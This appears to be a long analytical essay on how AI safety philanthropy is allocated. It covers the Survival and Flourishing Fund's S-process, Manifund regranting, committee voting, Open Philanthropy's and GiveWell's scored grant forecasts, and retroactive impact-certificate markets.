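In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its twelve recommenders into a Main Track of six, a Freedom Track of three and a Fairness Track of three. Some large grants depended almost entirely on one track. The Freedom Track provided $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 that the fund lists for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. The Main Track provided all $754,000 for SecureBio, a biosecurity group. These figures don't show whether one person was responsible for a grant or several recommenders in the track agreed.

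The fund also added a simulated recommender whose curves were the average of everyone else's. The simulated recommender directed only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total, but supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 that went to FAR AI, a technical research organisation. This suggests that many recommenders liked FAR AI but few put it first, much like X in the example.

The funder, Jaan Tallinn, kept a great deal of control. The fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to direct $2–4 million each, but the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million and the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million. Each track had three recommenders, so the average Freedom recommender directed nearly eight times as much as the average Fairness recommender. In 2021, the recommender who directed the most money directed only about twice as much as the one who directed the least.

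The recommenders' judgement is only useful if they have time to exercise it. Mowshowitz recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but by 2025 there were many good ones, some outgrowing the fund's ability to support them. In the 2026 round, recommenders had a nominal 30 hours for more than 200 applications, an average of less than nine minutes each. Mowshowitz says he has consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more. He already knew many of the applicants, but still felt "starved for time" and thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

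Another 2026 recommender is harsher in *SFF is very suboptimal*. The fund asked recommenders to glance at 150–200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each, and this recommender doesn't think they read a single application in full. The head of the organisation that runs the process replied that recommenders divided up the closer reading and had to form opinions on only 50 proposals. Their 30 hours would allow at most 36 minutes for each. The critic still guessed that the fund's grants achieve more than half of what a better system would achieve with the same money.

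The curves can also misrepresent what recommenders think. One recommender's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, until a colleague objected. In 2021, the default curve fell in a straight line to zero at the largest sum the applicant could use. An applicant with a plausible use for $1 million therefore kept half its initial value after receiving $500,000, while an equally good applicant who could use only $100,000 fell to zero at that amount. This gave applicants a clear incentive to ask for more.

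Recommenders in 2021 also avoided entering values that differed by orders of magnitude, although Mowshowitz thought their real valuations should have differed that much. Suppose a recommender believes the first dollar is worth 1,000 for one project and 10 for every other, and that the value of each further dollar to the first project falls in a straight line to zero at $1 million. That project would get $990,000 from the recommender before any other project got a dollar. If the recommender enters 20 instead of 1,000, the others start to receive money after the first project has received $500,000. Entering values that are closer together therefore spreads money more evenly than someone who believes in rare, enormous successes should want.

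### Regranting and the first Timaeus grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says an S-process round takes about six to eight months, although the fund can make smaller Speculation Grants sooner. Regranting is faster because each regrantor has a separate budget and doesn't need to wait for the others. Manifund's regrantors have had $50,000 to $400,000 each, according to *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025), a review by a Manifund employee.

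His leading example is the first grant to the team that became Timaeus. The team applied on Manifund for six months of funding to test "developmental interpretability", which studies how structure forms inside a model as it trains. They wanted to know whether sudden changes during training could explain that structure. They promised papers and a clear idea of whether the approach was worth pursuing. They had no other funding, though they had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and to Lightspeed Grants, another programme backed by Tallinn.

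Four regrantors gave a total of $143,200 in August 2023. The main one was Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd gave the rest. Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland, one of the team's founders, at MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers. Richardson thinks regranting works best in cases like this. A donor could know from public information that Hubinger was an expert, but only Hubinger had seen Hoogland's work closely enough to judge his next project.

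The early grant to Timaeus is a very good example, for regranting's supporters, of private knowledge leading to early funding. It is weaker evidence that the money made the project possible. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $426,000 for Timaeus later in 2023, and Richardson thinks the team would probably have found this later funding anyway. The regrantors' money mainly let the team start earlier, by months according to Hoogland, who also believes their public support helped the team raise money afterwards. Manifund has since valued its stake at 53 times the cost.

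Manifund (2026) argues more generally that many people's first $100,000 of grants as part-time grantmakers will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Most people know of a few good opportunities that a foundation wouldn't notice. In October 2023, for example, Joel Becker used $7,200 of his budget to pay for five weeks of work by Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, a research organisation. A foundation could easily spend more than $7,200 investigating a grant like this.

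Thirteen Manifund regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund says that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the value of the whole programme. That is true only if those successes are worth more than everything the programme has spent and wouldn't have happened without it. Otherwise, pointing to the best grants afterwards shows only that some went well.

Richardson also lists grants that he thinks suited regranting less well. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research organisation, for a benchmark that it kept largely confidential. Richardson worried that the benchmark might help companies build more capable models. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, which already had other funders and may have been growing too fast. These grants might still do a lot of good, but established organisations need an unusual backer less.

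### Committees and professional grantmakers

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes how the fund voted on grants. A principal investigator scored each application from −5 to +5, and other fund managers could add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if the average was above a threshold, which was historically between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 and four managers vote. The fund would reject a project that one manager scores at 5 and the others at 1, because the average is 2, but it would fund a project that all four score at 3. The S-process could easily fund the first project and reject the second.

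The managers didn't all use the scale the same way, so an average of their scores partly reflects their voting habits. One said they would usually give a low positive score to a grant they weakly considered harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave such grants a negative score and offered to change it.

Still, committees sometimes fund unusual projects. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund used independent voting and discussion to choose 23 grants worth $923,150. Its *April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019) include $28,000 to give copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about scientific thinking to contestants at mathematics olympiads. A committee whose members have unusual tastes can evidently agree on unusual projects, so the choice of members may matter as much as the voting rule.

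Application deadlines can also keep good projects out. *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, by a former chair, says that the fund replaced three fixed rounds a year with applications at any time, while still voting on grants. The chair guessed that this change substantially increased the fund's impact by bringing in projects that other funders would have missed.

Professional grantmakers combine individual judgement with a foundation's checks. A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team in 2026 describes three kinds of work. The first is investigating proposals and improving them, for instance by changing the budget or making later payments depend on progress. The second is creating opportunities, such as by deciding that the field needs a new organisation and finding someone to found it. The rest, about a third of this grantmaker's time, was spent on advising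 grantees, writing strategy memos and similar tasks. A pathway model can help grantmakers compare finished proposals, but it is much less useful for noticing good projects that nobody has proposed yet.

The same grantmaker gives a different explanation of why organisations reject good projects. After months in the field, a specialist may find a grant obviously worthwhile but still have to persuade the executive who must approve it, who has little time to learn why. The grantmaker also saw promising proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. A rough estimate from March 2026 puts the number of people investigating AI safety grants full-time at only 30 to 60 worldwide. If they direct $1 billion a year, that is about $17–33 million each. This supports Manifund's case for also using part-time grantmakers, though hiring more professionals would help too.

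### Favouritism and shared networks

Hubinger could judge Hoogland well because he had mentored him, but that relationship could also have biased him. Anyone who relies on personal knowledge faces this problem. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $30,000 to Anand Srinivasan on the recommendation of Alex Zhu, a fund member who had founded a company with him. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, spent $250,000 of his Manifund budget on a publishing project at his own organisation. Richardson thought this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting, because a donor who wanted to support the Center could have given to it directly. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example and said there had been more time to see results from his earlier grant for a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

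Strict conflict rules would prevent some favouritism, but they would also exclude the people who know most about an applicant. The S-process partly solves this problem. In 2021, recommenders with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but couldn't fund it, though other recommenders could. MIRI's 2025 grant shows that this can work. Two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were in the Main Track, which provided only $46,000 of the $1.6 million grant. Recommenders may still find it hard to be frank about an organisation whose leaders are in the same meetings.

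Disclosure can't solve the wider problem that funders and applicants often know the same people. Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $9.6 million in one 2021 round went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The fund had no formal link to the movement. Mowshowitz, who isn't a member, thought familiarity made recommenders more willing to trust these applicants, especially when time was short. An equally able but unknown researcher would have had to persuade them with an application they might barely read.

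Supporters reply that unusual projects are more likely to be funded when many people control independent budgets. Suppose each of twelve funders has a 20% chance of recognising the merit of a strange but excellent project. If their judgements are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one will. But if they all rely on the same few contacts, the chance could be as low as 20%. The four Timaeus regrantors were probably not fully independent, since Kidd helps to run MATS, where Hubinger had mentored Hoogland. Giving budgets to people in different countries and research traditions would do more to avoid shared errors than adding more people from the same circle.

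Truly independent budgets also create the opposite danger, that a harmful project gets funded. If each of twelve funders has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 72% chance that at least one will want to fund it. Discussion reduces this risk. In 2021, recommenders dropped several organisations after colleagues argued that those organisations would do harm. But the more weight funders give to one another's objections, the less independent their decisions become. A sensible compromise would be to let one enthusiast fund a project that others consider useless, but require more agreement if several of them think it harmful.

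### Reasons that nobody can check

A grantmaker who relies on intuition can be hard to distinguish from one who merely likes the applicant. The usual reply is to publish the reasons. The Long-Term Future Fund did this in 2019, and where time allowed, the member most enthusiastic about each grant wrote the explanation. Oliver Habryka was especially candid. When he recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student, he wrote that he thought Turner's line of research was very unlikely to solve the central problems. He admired the way Turner worked, and relied on other researchers who had a higher opinion of the research. A reader can disagree with this reasoning or ask those researchers for their views.

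Zhu's explanations were much harder to check. He recommended three researchers for $30,000 each, and for all three he said he found their research directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to them. This may have been true, and even a good reason to fund them, but outsiders have almost no way to check it. Habryka himself warned that the thinking behind his decisions was often hard to put into a few paragraphs. The former Coefficient Giving grantmaker also says that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe, so outsiders have to take them on trust.

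If funders can't check the reasons for a decision, they can still judge people by their results. Manifund plans to start regrantors with modest budgets and give more to those who make good grants. This is easier than reviewing every decision in detail, but it requires patience and some way of recognising a good grant. A regrantor who makes ten grants, each with a 10% chance of a major success, has a 35% chance of having none, so a funder who rewarded only major successes would pass over about a third of such regrantors.

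## The case for recording predictions and scoring them

A funder may have to wait ten years to see whether a regrantor has backed a major success, but within two years the funder can find out whether a team hired the engineer it wanted, released its code and persuaded anyone else to use it. Supporters of scored predictions want grantmakers to put a probability on events like these for each grant, and later count how often they were right. They argue that a funder that can't measure impact should at least check its other expectations, because otherwise it could misjudge grantees for years without noticing. They don't claim that the scores measure impact.

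Written probabilities are also useful before any results arrive. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's early work on forecasting, noted in an internal document that Prieto describes that an investigator who calls a milestone likely could mean 55% or 90%. He added that people easily forget what they expected of a grantee. An investigator who wrote down a 90% chance of three papers can't easily claim afterwards to have realistically hoped for only one.

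### How Open Philanthropy recorded and scored predictions

Open Philanthropy began recording forecasts about its grants in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. In October of that year, Muehlhauser (2016) admitted in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that Open Philanthropy had at first paid little attention to how anyone would score the forecasts.

An early forecast about AI safety shows the problem. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) announced $5,555,550 over five years for a new research centre. It gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think it had a "reasonably good reputation". If the forecast failed, the score wouldn't show which half was wrong. The grant provided about $1.1 million a year,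 so the funder was forecasting spending that it largely paid for. The reputation test also gets easier to pass with every adviser the funder asks. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2021 with nearly $12 million, but doesn't appear to have published how the forecast turned out.

By 2022, each of the organisation's grant write-ups had an optional section for the investigator's predictions, with a suggestion to look through the write-up for "expectations or worries" to turn into forecasts. The investigator filled in a table with a probability, an event and a date, and left space for a score of true, false or not assessed. Write-ups typically had three to eight predictions. Once the organisation approved the grant, staff copied the predictions into a database. The investigator usually scored them when considering a renewal, since that was when they found out how the first grant had gone.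 If there was no renewal, staff asked for scores after the predictions came due. Dashboards showed each investigator and each team how often the predicted events had happened at each level of confidence.

Most of the published sample predictions are about milestones. One gives a 20% chance that researchers would run a human challenge trial, which deliberately infects volunteers, on a Covid-19 vaccine candidate by July 2022. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto 2022), a set of slides, includes examples closer to safety research in a sample table about the Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford. The table gives an 80% chance that the institute would hire two postdocs, a 60% chance that it would publish three peer-reviewed papers on population ethics, and a 40% chance that it would hold a workshop on forecasting existential risk. Prieto marked the workshop prediction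 true because he was speaking at the workshop. None of these events shows whether the institute's research was good.

The remaining samples are forecasts of an expert's later opinion of the work or of the funder's own renewal decision. A renewal forecast can help a funder plan its budget, but it's a poor test of whether the funder understands the grantee, because the investigator who makes the forecast will usually influence the decision.

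### The 2022 results

By 16 March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were due. They had scored 743 as true or false, and Prieto published the counts at each level of confidence:

| Stated probability | Scored | Came true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
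| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

Each row includes its upper limit, so a prediction of exactly 20% belongs in the second row. The shares mostly rise with the stated probabilities and stay fairly close to them.

The average Brier score was 0.217, where lower is better. Prieto splits it into miscalibration, resolution and outcome variance:

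0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Miscalibration was tiny, and removing it completely would have improved the score only to 0.213. The forecasts did much worse on resolution, which was 0.037. That is only 15% of the possible maximum, which was 0.25 because about half the events happened. A forecaster could get the same resolution by sorting the events into two equal groups, if 69% of the events in one group and 31% in the other happened.

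This gives funders modest help in choosing between grants. Predictions above 50% came true 68% of the time, and the rest did 35% of the time. If a funder picks one prediction at random from each group, both events or neither will happen 44% of the time. When only one happens, it is the one with the higher forecast about 80% of the time.

Even so, investigators may not have been able to tell good grantees from bad ones, because some of the resolution comes from differences between the questions. Suppose a funder gives every grantee a 70% chance of hiring on time and a 30% chance of publishing in a leading journal. If 69% of the hires and 31% of the publications happen, the funder's resolution is 0.036, close to Open Philanthropy's 0.037, even though every grantee got the same forecasts. Prieto's figures don't show how much of Open Philanthropy's resolution came from knowing the grantees. They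 could also understate investigators' skill, because all these grants had already been approved, and a funder who is good at rejecting weak teams may find the remaining ones hard to tell apart.

Muehlhauser thought people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but better resolution requires gathering information about each question. Investigators made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. One reader suggested that they might also have chosen the events they were most unsure about, which would lower resolution however skilled they were. About a third of the scored predictions had probabilities between 40% and 60%.

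Comparisons with other forecasters don't settle whether a score of 0.217 is good. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, and the community on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, averaged 0.150. But both groups answered different questions from Open Philanthropy's investigators and could update their forecasts as news arrived, while the investigators forecast each question only once.

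### Overconfidence and long horizons

Prieto reported that the organisation was reasonably well calibrated except above 90%, where only five of eight predictions came true. If each of the eight had a 95% chance and the outcomes were independent, three or more would fail about 0.6% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But eight predictions are too few to tell how overconfident the investigators were. By Prieto's formula, the 90% credible interval for the true frequency runs from about 35% to 83%. Several failures could also have come from one investigator or one troubled grant. The practical effect was small, because these eight were only 1% of the scored predictions. If their stated probabilities averaged 95%, correcting them would have improved the overall score by about 0.001.

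Investigators were probably overconfident elsewhere too, but more mildly. In the online discussion of the Open Philanthropy report, a reader pointed out that unlikely events had happened slightly more often than forecast, and likely events slightly less often. Prieto then fitted a straight line to the calibration curve. A slope of 1 would mean that the frequency of events rose at the same rate as the stated probabilities. The 95% confidence interval for the slope was 0.772 to 0.996, which suggests that investigators should have moved most of their forecasts a little closer to 50%.

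Prieto found no clear relation between accuracy and time horizon, although distant events are usually harder to forecast. About three-quarters of the predictions were for less than three years ahead, and the longer ones may have concerned easier events, such as simple processes that take a long time, like publishing a finished paper. He compared the predictions with those on PredictionBook, a site where people choose their own questions and long-range forecasts tend to score better than short-range ones. In the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers chose the questions, accuracy fell as the horizon grew. Any prediction for four or more years ahead that had come due by March 2022 must also date from about the first two years of the system. A safety funder therefore can't conclude from this result that it would forecast a grant's effects in 2030 as well as next year's hiring.

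### Self-scoring and missing results

Investigators wrote and scored their own predictions, because they were usually the people in contact with the grantee. A few generous decisions could noticeably improve the results. If an investigator gives an event an 80% chance and marks an ambiguous failure as true, the squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.04. Twenty such decisions among the 743 predictions would lower the average score by 0.016, nearly half the gap between 0.217 and the 0.25 that someone would score by always saying 50%. Nobody has shown that this happened, but there was no independent check to rule it out.

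Investigators could also choose easy questions. Prieto said he was "very scared of Goodhart's Law", the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. A probability in a write-up also helps to argue for the grant, so an investigator might raise it to look confident. Although the prompt asked for worries, only 2% of the predictions were about bad outcomes, so Prieto couldn't test whether staff were too optimistic about them.

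Another 487 predictions, 36% of those due, had not yet been scored. Many were about active grants that the organisation might renew, and their scores could easily differ from the rest. If the overdue predictions averaged 0.25, the combined score would be about 0.23, and if they averaged 0.15, it would be about 0.19. Staff had also marked 115 due predictions as not assessed, sometimes because the wording was vague or checking would have taken too long. A further 57 had no end date, so nobody could ever mark them false.

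Some of these problems would be easier to fix if outsiders wrote and scored the questions. By 2022, Open Philanthropy was experimenting with having someone other than the investigator suggest predictions. Prieto doubted that it could do this for every grant, because outsiders would need a lot of confidential background and investigators had little time to explain it. He also worried that outside scorers might strain relations with grantees. Some colleagues thought predictions weren't worth writing because they had little connection with the decisions. Prieto suggested that investigators might do better to spend less time on individual grants and more on broad questions of strategy.

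### No separate figures for AI safety

The 743 scored predictions cover all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including farm animal welfare and global health. Neither Open Philanthropy nor its successor appears to have published an accuracy figure for AI safety alone. Prieto reports that 75% of focus areas had Brier scores below 0.25, but he doesn't name them. His slides give the same percentage for individual predictions, so one of the two may be a mistake. If the report is right, about a quarter of the focus areas did no better than someone who always says 50%, and AI safety could be one of them.

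There don't seem to be any later figures either. Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program* that his forecasting team had taken over the internal predictions and would occasionally publish what it learned, but the only example he gave was the 2022 report. Coefficient Giving has since closed its Forecasting Fund, which supported outside projects, but it still describes its grantmakers as often making probabilistic predictions about grants, so it should have several more years of data. Publishing the AI safety results, with the number of overdue predictions, would probably take little work and would be more relevant to safety funders than the overall score from 2022.

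### GiveWell's review of global health forecasts

The nearest comparison comes from global health, where outcomes are generally easier to measure. GiveWell recommends funding for health and poverty programmes, and it often forecasts both what they will do and what its own researchers will later conclude about them. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reviewed 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 that staff made between 2021 and 2023.

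GiveWell called its score "reasonable" but gave no figure in its article. Events that staff thought unlikely happened a little more often than predicted, and events they thought likely happened a little less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened. Open Philanthropy's results show the same mild overconfidence. Neither organisation had anyone independent check a sample of its scores.

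GiveWell's main lesson was about how to write forecast questions. In January 2022 it funded the charity Evidence Action to provide water treatment, and gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness would be "equal to or greater than 6x to 8x cash", or six to eight times as good as giving people money. By then, staff hadn't updated the estimate because they didn't have enough new data. GiveWell planned to score the forecast once they had updated it, but that would change the forecast, because the deadline was part of it. The forecast also had no single threshold, so if the estimate came out at seven times as good as cash, one person could mark it true and another false.

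GiveWell concluded that both its staff and the organisations it funds were often too optimistic about timelines. It put its forecasts in a single database, planned training in writing and making predictions, and started a staff tournament on events such as elections and the Olympics. It also posted questions on Metaculus. *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series* reports that five people shared $3,500 for their comments, which GiveWell used to check its reasoning. In March 2025, GiveWell paid the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. $72,000 for predictions about US foreign aid. This is close to Prieto's idea of forecasting broad questions that affect many grants.

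GiveWell planned to repeat its review at the end of 2024 and every year after that, but doesn't appear to have published another round. If an organisation that specialises in measuring results struggles to write forecasts it can score on time, safety funders will probably find it harder.

### Three predictions for a safety research grant

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many old long-range forecasts were too imprecise to judge, and that even precise ones could be hard to check because the necessary information was missing. A funder can avoid many of these problems by deciding in advance who will score a prediction, what evidence they will use, and what happens if that evidence never appears.

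The $400,000 lie detector project is a good test. The earlier milestone, catching at least four in five planted lies, sounds precise, but a detector that flagged every statement would pass. If the grant starts in January 2027, the funder could write these instead:

1. There is a 60% chance that by 31 August 2028 the team will release a detector that catches at least 80% of planted lies and wrongly flags at most 5% of true statements, in two openly available models named in the grant agreement. A researcher with no stake in the grant will test it on each model with 500 statements that the team hasn't seen, half of them lies. The prediction is false if the code isn't public by the deadline or the researcher can't run it after two days' work. It is void if the funder withdraws the money.

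2. There is a 7% chance that by 31 December 2030 one of five named AI companies will publicly report using the detector, or a method it credits to the team, to test a model before release. The scorer will read only the companies' own safety reports and papers. A company's successor counts if the company merges or changes its name. Secret use doesn't count, so the prediction is false if no such report exists by the deadline.

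3. There is a 45% chance that reviewers will rank this project among the best three of the ten projects funded in the same round. In January 2030, a colleague who worked on none of the grants will draw three reviewers by lot from a list fixed in 2027, and replace anyone with a conflict of interest. The reviewers will rank the projects by how much the field would lose without their published work. Projects with no published work come last, the average rank decides the order, and the colleague breaks ties by lot.

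The first prediction is a milestone, and its result barely depends on anyone's opinion. The 60% and the thresholds are guesses, and an investigator could choose thresholds that are easy to meet. One reader of Prieto's report avoids this in his own forecasts by sometimes drawing the threshold at random from a reasonable range. Here, a colleague could draw a catch rate at random between 60% and 95% before the investigator gives a probability.

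For the second prediction, an investigator who thinks there's a 10% chance that a company will use the detector should enter a number below 10%, since the company might use it without reporting it. The scorer doesn't have to decide whether the company would have found a similar method without the grant.

The third is the most informative about a funder's ability to choose grants. All ten projects face the same test and exactly three will pass, so the funder's probabilities should add up to 300%. A funder that gives every project 30% will be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution. To do better, it has to distinguish between its grantees, and it can't give every promising team 60%. The reviewers may still be wrong about which research matters, and three years may be too soon to know.

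A funder of small grants may not have time to make all three predictions, but it could make only the ranking, since one panel can score ten grants at once.

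## The case for paying after results are known

If a panel can rank ten projects once their results are out, a funder could hold some money back until then and pay the teams that did best. Supporters of retroactive funding, which pays for work according to its value in hindsight, think large funders should do this because good research is easier to recognise than to predict. Investors would fund the researchers in the meantime and bear the losses when projects fail. The funder would only have to judge what finished projects achieved, though it is unclear whether evaluators can do that reliably for AI safety.

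### Christiano's certificates and Buterin's oracle

The idea came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *Certificates of impact*, Christiano (2014) suggested that anyone who does something good could issue a certificate for it and sell it. The buyer would treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed, and so would pay as much for it as they would have paid to make the deed happen. In one of his examples, a research group pays researchers for certificates of their work, then sells the certificates to funders. The group, rather than the funders, has to predict which researchers will succeed. Christiano and Katja Grace began buying certificates the following year, though *Why certificates?* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) described the result as a thin market.

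Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, later made a similar proposal with Optimism, a company that builds on the network. Matuschak explains in *Retroactive public goods funding* that a "Results Oracle" would commit in advance to rewarding projects that proved valuable. It could pay the projects that experts choose, or pay through project tokens whose price would reflect the reward traders expect.

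Optimism has tried paying in hindsight on a large scale. In the round described in Optimism's *RetroPGF2*, 69 voters divided 10 million of its tokens among projects that supported its software. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, puts total funding for Ethereum's public-goods schemes, not all of them retroactive, at over $150 million, but still lists measuring impact as an unsolved problem. These schemes paid for Ethereum's own public goods, so they offer little evidence about AI safety research.

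### How a price becomes a forecast

Suppose a team needs $20,000 for a safety project. A large funder has promised to pay $100,000 for the result if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. An impact certificate would work like this:

1. The team issues a certificate that entitles its owners to whatever the funder later pays.
2. Investors bid for shares. An investor who thinks success is 30% likely values the whole certificate at 0.3 × $100,000 = $30,000, before discounting for delay or risk.
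3. At that valuation, the investor buys two-thirds of the certificate for $20,000, and the team keeps the other third.
4. The team does the work, while investors buy and sell shares as news arrives.
5. If the project succeeds, the investor receives about $66,700 and the team about $33,300. If it fails, the investor loses the $20,000.

The investor would only break even on average at this price, so most investors would wait for a lower one. The same investor would expect a $10,000 profit from buying the whole certificate for $20,000. The team can raise its money as long as somebody with $20,000 thinks success is more than 20% likely.

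Anyone who knows about the $100,000 promise can read a $30,000 price as a 30% forecast. Someone who believes the chance is 50% has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. Unlike a milestone forecast, the price also reflects how much a success would be worth. A 3% chance of $1 million would also make a certificate worth $30,000, so investors have a reason to look for unlikely but very valuable successes.

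The price also depends on more than the investor's forecast. If the funder will pay in three years and the investor wants a return of 10% a year, the $30,000 falls to about $22,500. If the investor is also only 80% sure that the funder will keep its promise, it falls to about $18,000. The team then couldn't raise its $20,000, and an outsider would read the price as an 18% forecast even though the investor's forecast is still 30%. An investor who wants to help the project may instead knowingly overpay.

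Another problem Christiano saw is that funders may pay for work that would have happened anyway. For example, some physicists would do some cosmology without this funding, but cosmology funders would still have to buy their certificates. AI companies that publish safety research for their own reasons could be paid in the same way. Christiano guessed that the scheme would also lead to enough neglected work to outweigh these payments.

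### The 2023 market in forecasting projects

In 2023, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten ran a small test of paying after results are known, with the company behind the prediction-market site Manifold. The test, held on Manifund, covered only forecasting projects, so it didn't test the method on AI safety research. According to the blog's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*, investors needed a net worth above $1 million or an income of at least $200,000 because of legal uncertainty. Alexander offered $20,000 for finished work, and another donor's offer raised the possible total to $40,000.

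Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* reports that investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Six months later, five judges valued the projects, and by their median valuations only one had made its investors a profit. The organisers, Alexander and Austin Chen of Manifund, then raised their offers for two others they especially liked, which made both profitable and brought the total value of the projects to about $31,000.

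The clear winner was a set of workshops on reasoning at the University of Maryland. An investor had bought the whole certificate for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. The teacher had kept no shares, so the investor received all the money.

Investors were otherwise poor at predicting what the judges would want. They put $8,000, their largest investment, into subsidising markets on Polymarket, a betting site, and the judges struggled to see what this added. The organisers later valued the Base Rate Times, a news-style display of prediction markets, at $6,000, but nobody had invested in it. Its founder had asked investors to value it at $20,000, so they were right to refuse. He could have asked an ordinary grantmaker to cover just his costs.

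Alexander gave the trial four out of ten. The investors' bids implied a total value of about $45,000, more than the organisers had ever offered to pay, so their losses don't prove that they forecast badly. Some investors may have meant part of their money as a donation.

The judges also had to make forecasts. Devansh Mehta's project, a market in certificates for Indian journalism, was still unfinished at the deadline. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander let its owners choose between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 after the project had finished. Safety research would often raise the same difficulty. An AI company might adopt a lie detector only years after the paper on it comes out, so a funder who pays on publication is still predicting most of its value.

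### The 2024 market and its pricing rule

The next year's market had a wider scope. Alexander first gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, then let applicants he had turned down look for investors. Manifund reports that 12 of them raised about $50,000 at a combined valuation of about $200,000, which is the total later funders would have to pay for the investors to break even. Roughly $17,000 of the investment came from small budgets, mostly of $500, that Manifund handed out when too few investors appeared. Investors could give any profits to charity but couldn't keep them.

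Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)* told later funders to pay what they would have granted in advance, "multiplied by a probability of success", but its example divides by the probability. If the Long-Term Future Fund would have given $20,000 to an AI safety conference with a 50% chance of going well, it should pay $40,000 once the conference has gone well. Division is the sensible reading, because a funder who pays $40,000 half the time spends $20,000 on average, the same as with ordinary grants. Multiplication would give $10,000, which is too little for any investor to put up the original $20,000.

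The rule doesn't work for a project that the funder would have rejected, because there is no advance grant to divide. In the earlier example, a funder who put the chance of success at 10% would have valued the project at $10,000 and refused to spend $20,000 on it. The market needs investors who can judge such a project better than the funder. A reader of Manifund's announcement raised a similar case, and one reply was that the funder should pay the full value of the success. That would cost a well-calibrated funder $10,000 on average, the same as its own valuation.

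Paying full value means the funder has less money for other projects. If Alice needs $1 to produce something worth $10 to a funder, an ordinary grant leaves the funder with $9 to spend elsewhere. In a market where the funder pays $10, that $9 goes to Alice and her investors. The funder then gains only if the market finds or improves projects that the funder would have missed, or if the recipients spend the $9 on equally good causes.

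Some of the 2024 projects did concern AI safety. *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*, a question on Manifold, lists AI Safety Tokyo's first year among the successful fundraisers. Another was a plan for educational videos, including one on AI risk. Neither was a research project. The later funders were due to pay in 2025, but Manifund doesn't appear to have published any results.

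Manifund had come closer to research in 2023, when it offered certificates for entries to Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, an essay competition. It had no official partnership with the contest and attracted few entries, none of which won.

### Why the markets stayed small

By spring 2024, Manifund had not yet found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. In a market for projects that served Manifold's own community, the best projects had raised no money in advance, which suggested that a simple prize would have worked just as well. Both founders and investors found the mechanism confusing.

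In 2026, Chen said that Manifund had hoped to prove the idea with small tests, but that it wasn't worth the complication at this scale. Few people have the time and skill to invest in early projects, and organising them is expensive. When he proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference that year, with Christiano and Alexander among the speakers, nobody signed up. He still thinks markets are the best known way to coordinate very large sums, a view that the small tests neither support nor can refute.

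Chen now argues that founders could get many of the benefits by starting ordinary companies. Investors would buy shares, and a large funder could later pay the company a prize or buy shares at a higher price. Manifund has examples of investors buying shares, including AISTOF, an AI safety fund, which invested $400,000 in Equistamp. Manifund also encourages donors to promise payment for specific pieces of safety work. But many of the field's leading organisations, including METR and Resolution, are nonprofits, so they have no shares to sell.

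### How SFF settles its Speculation Grants

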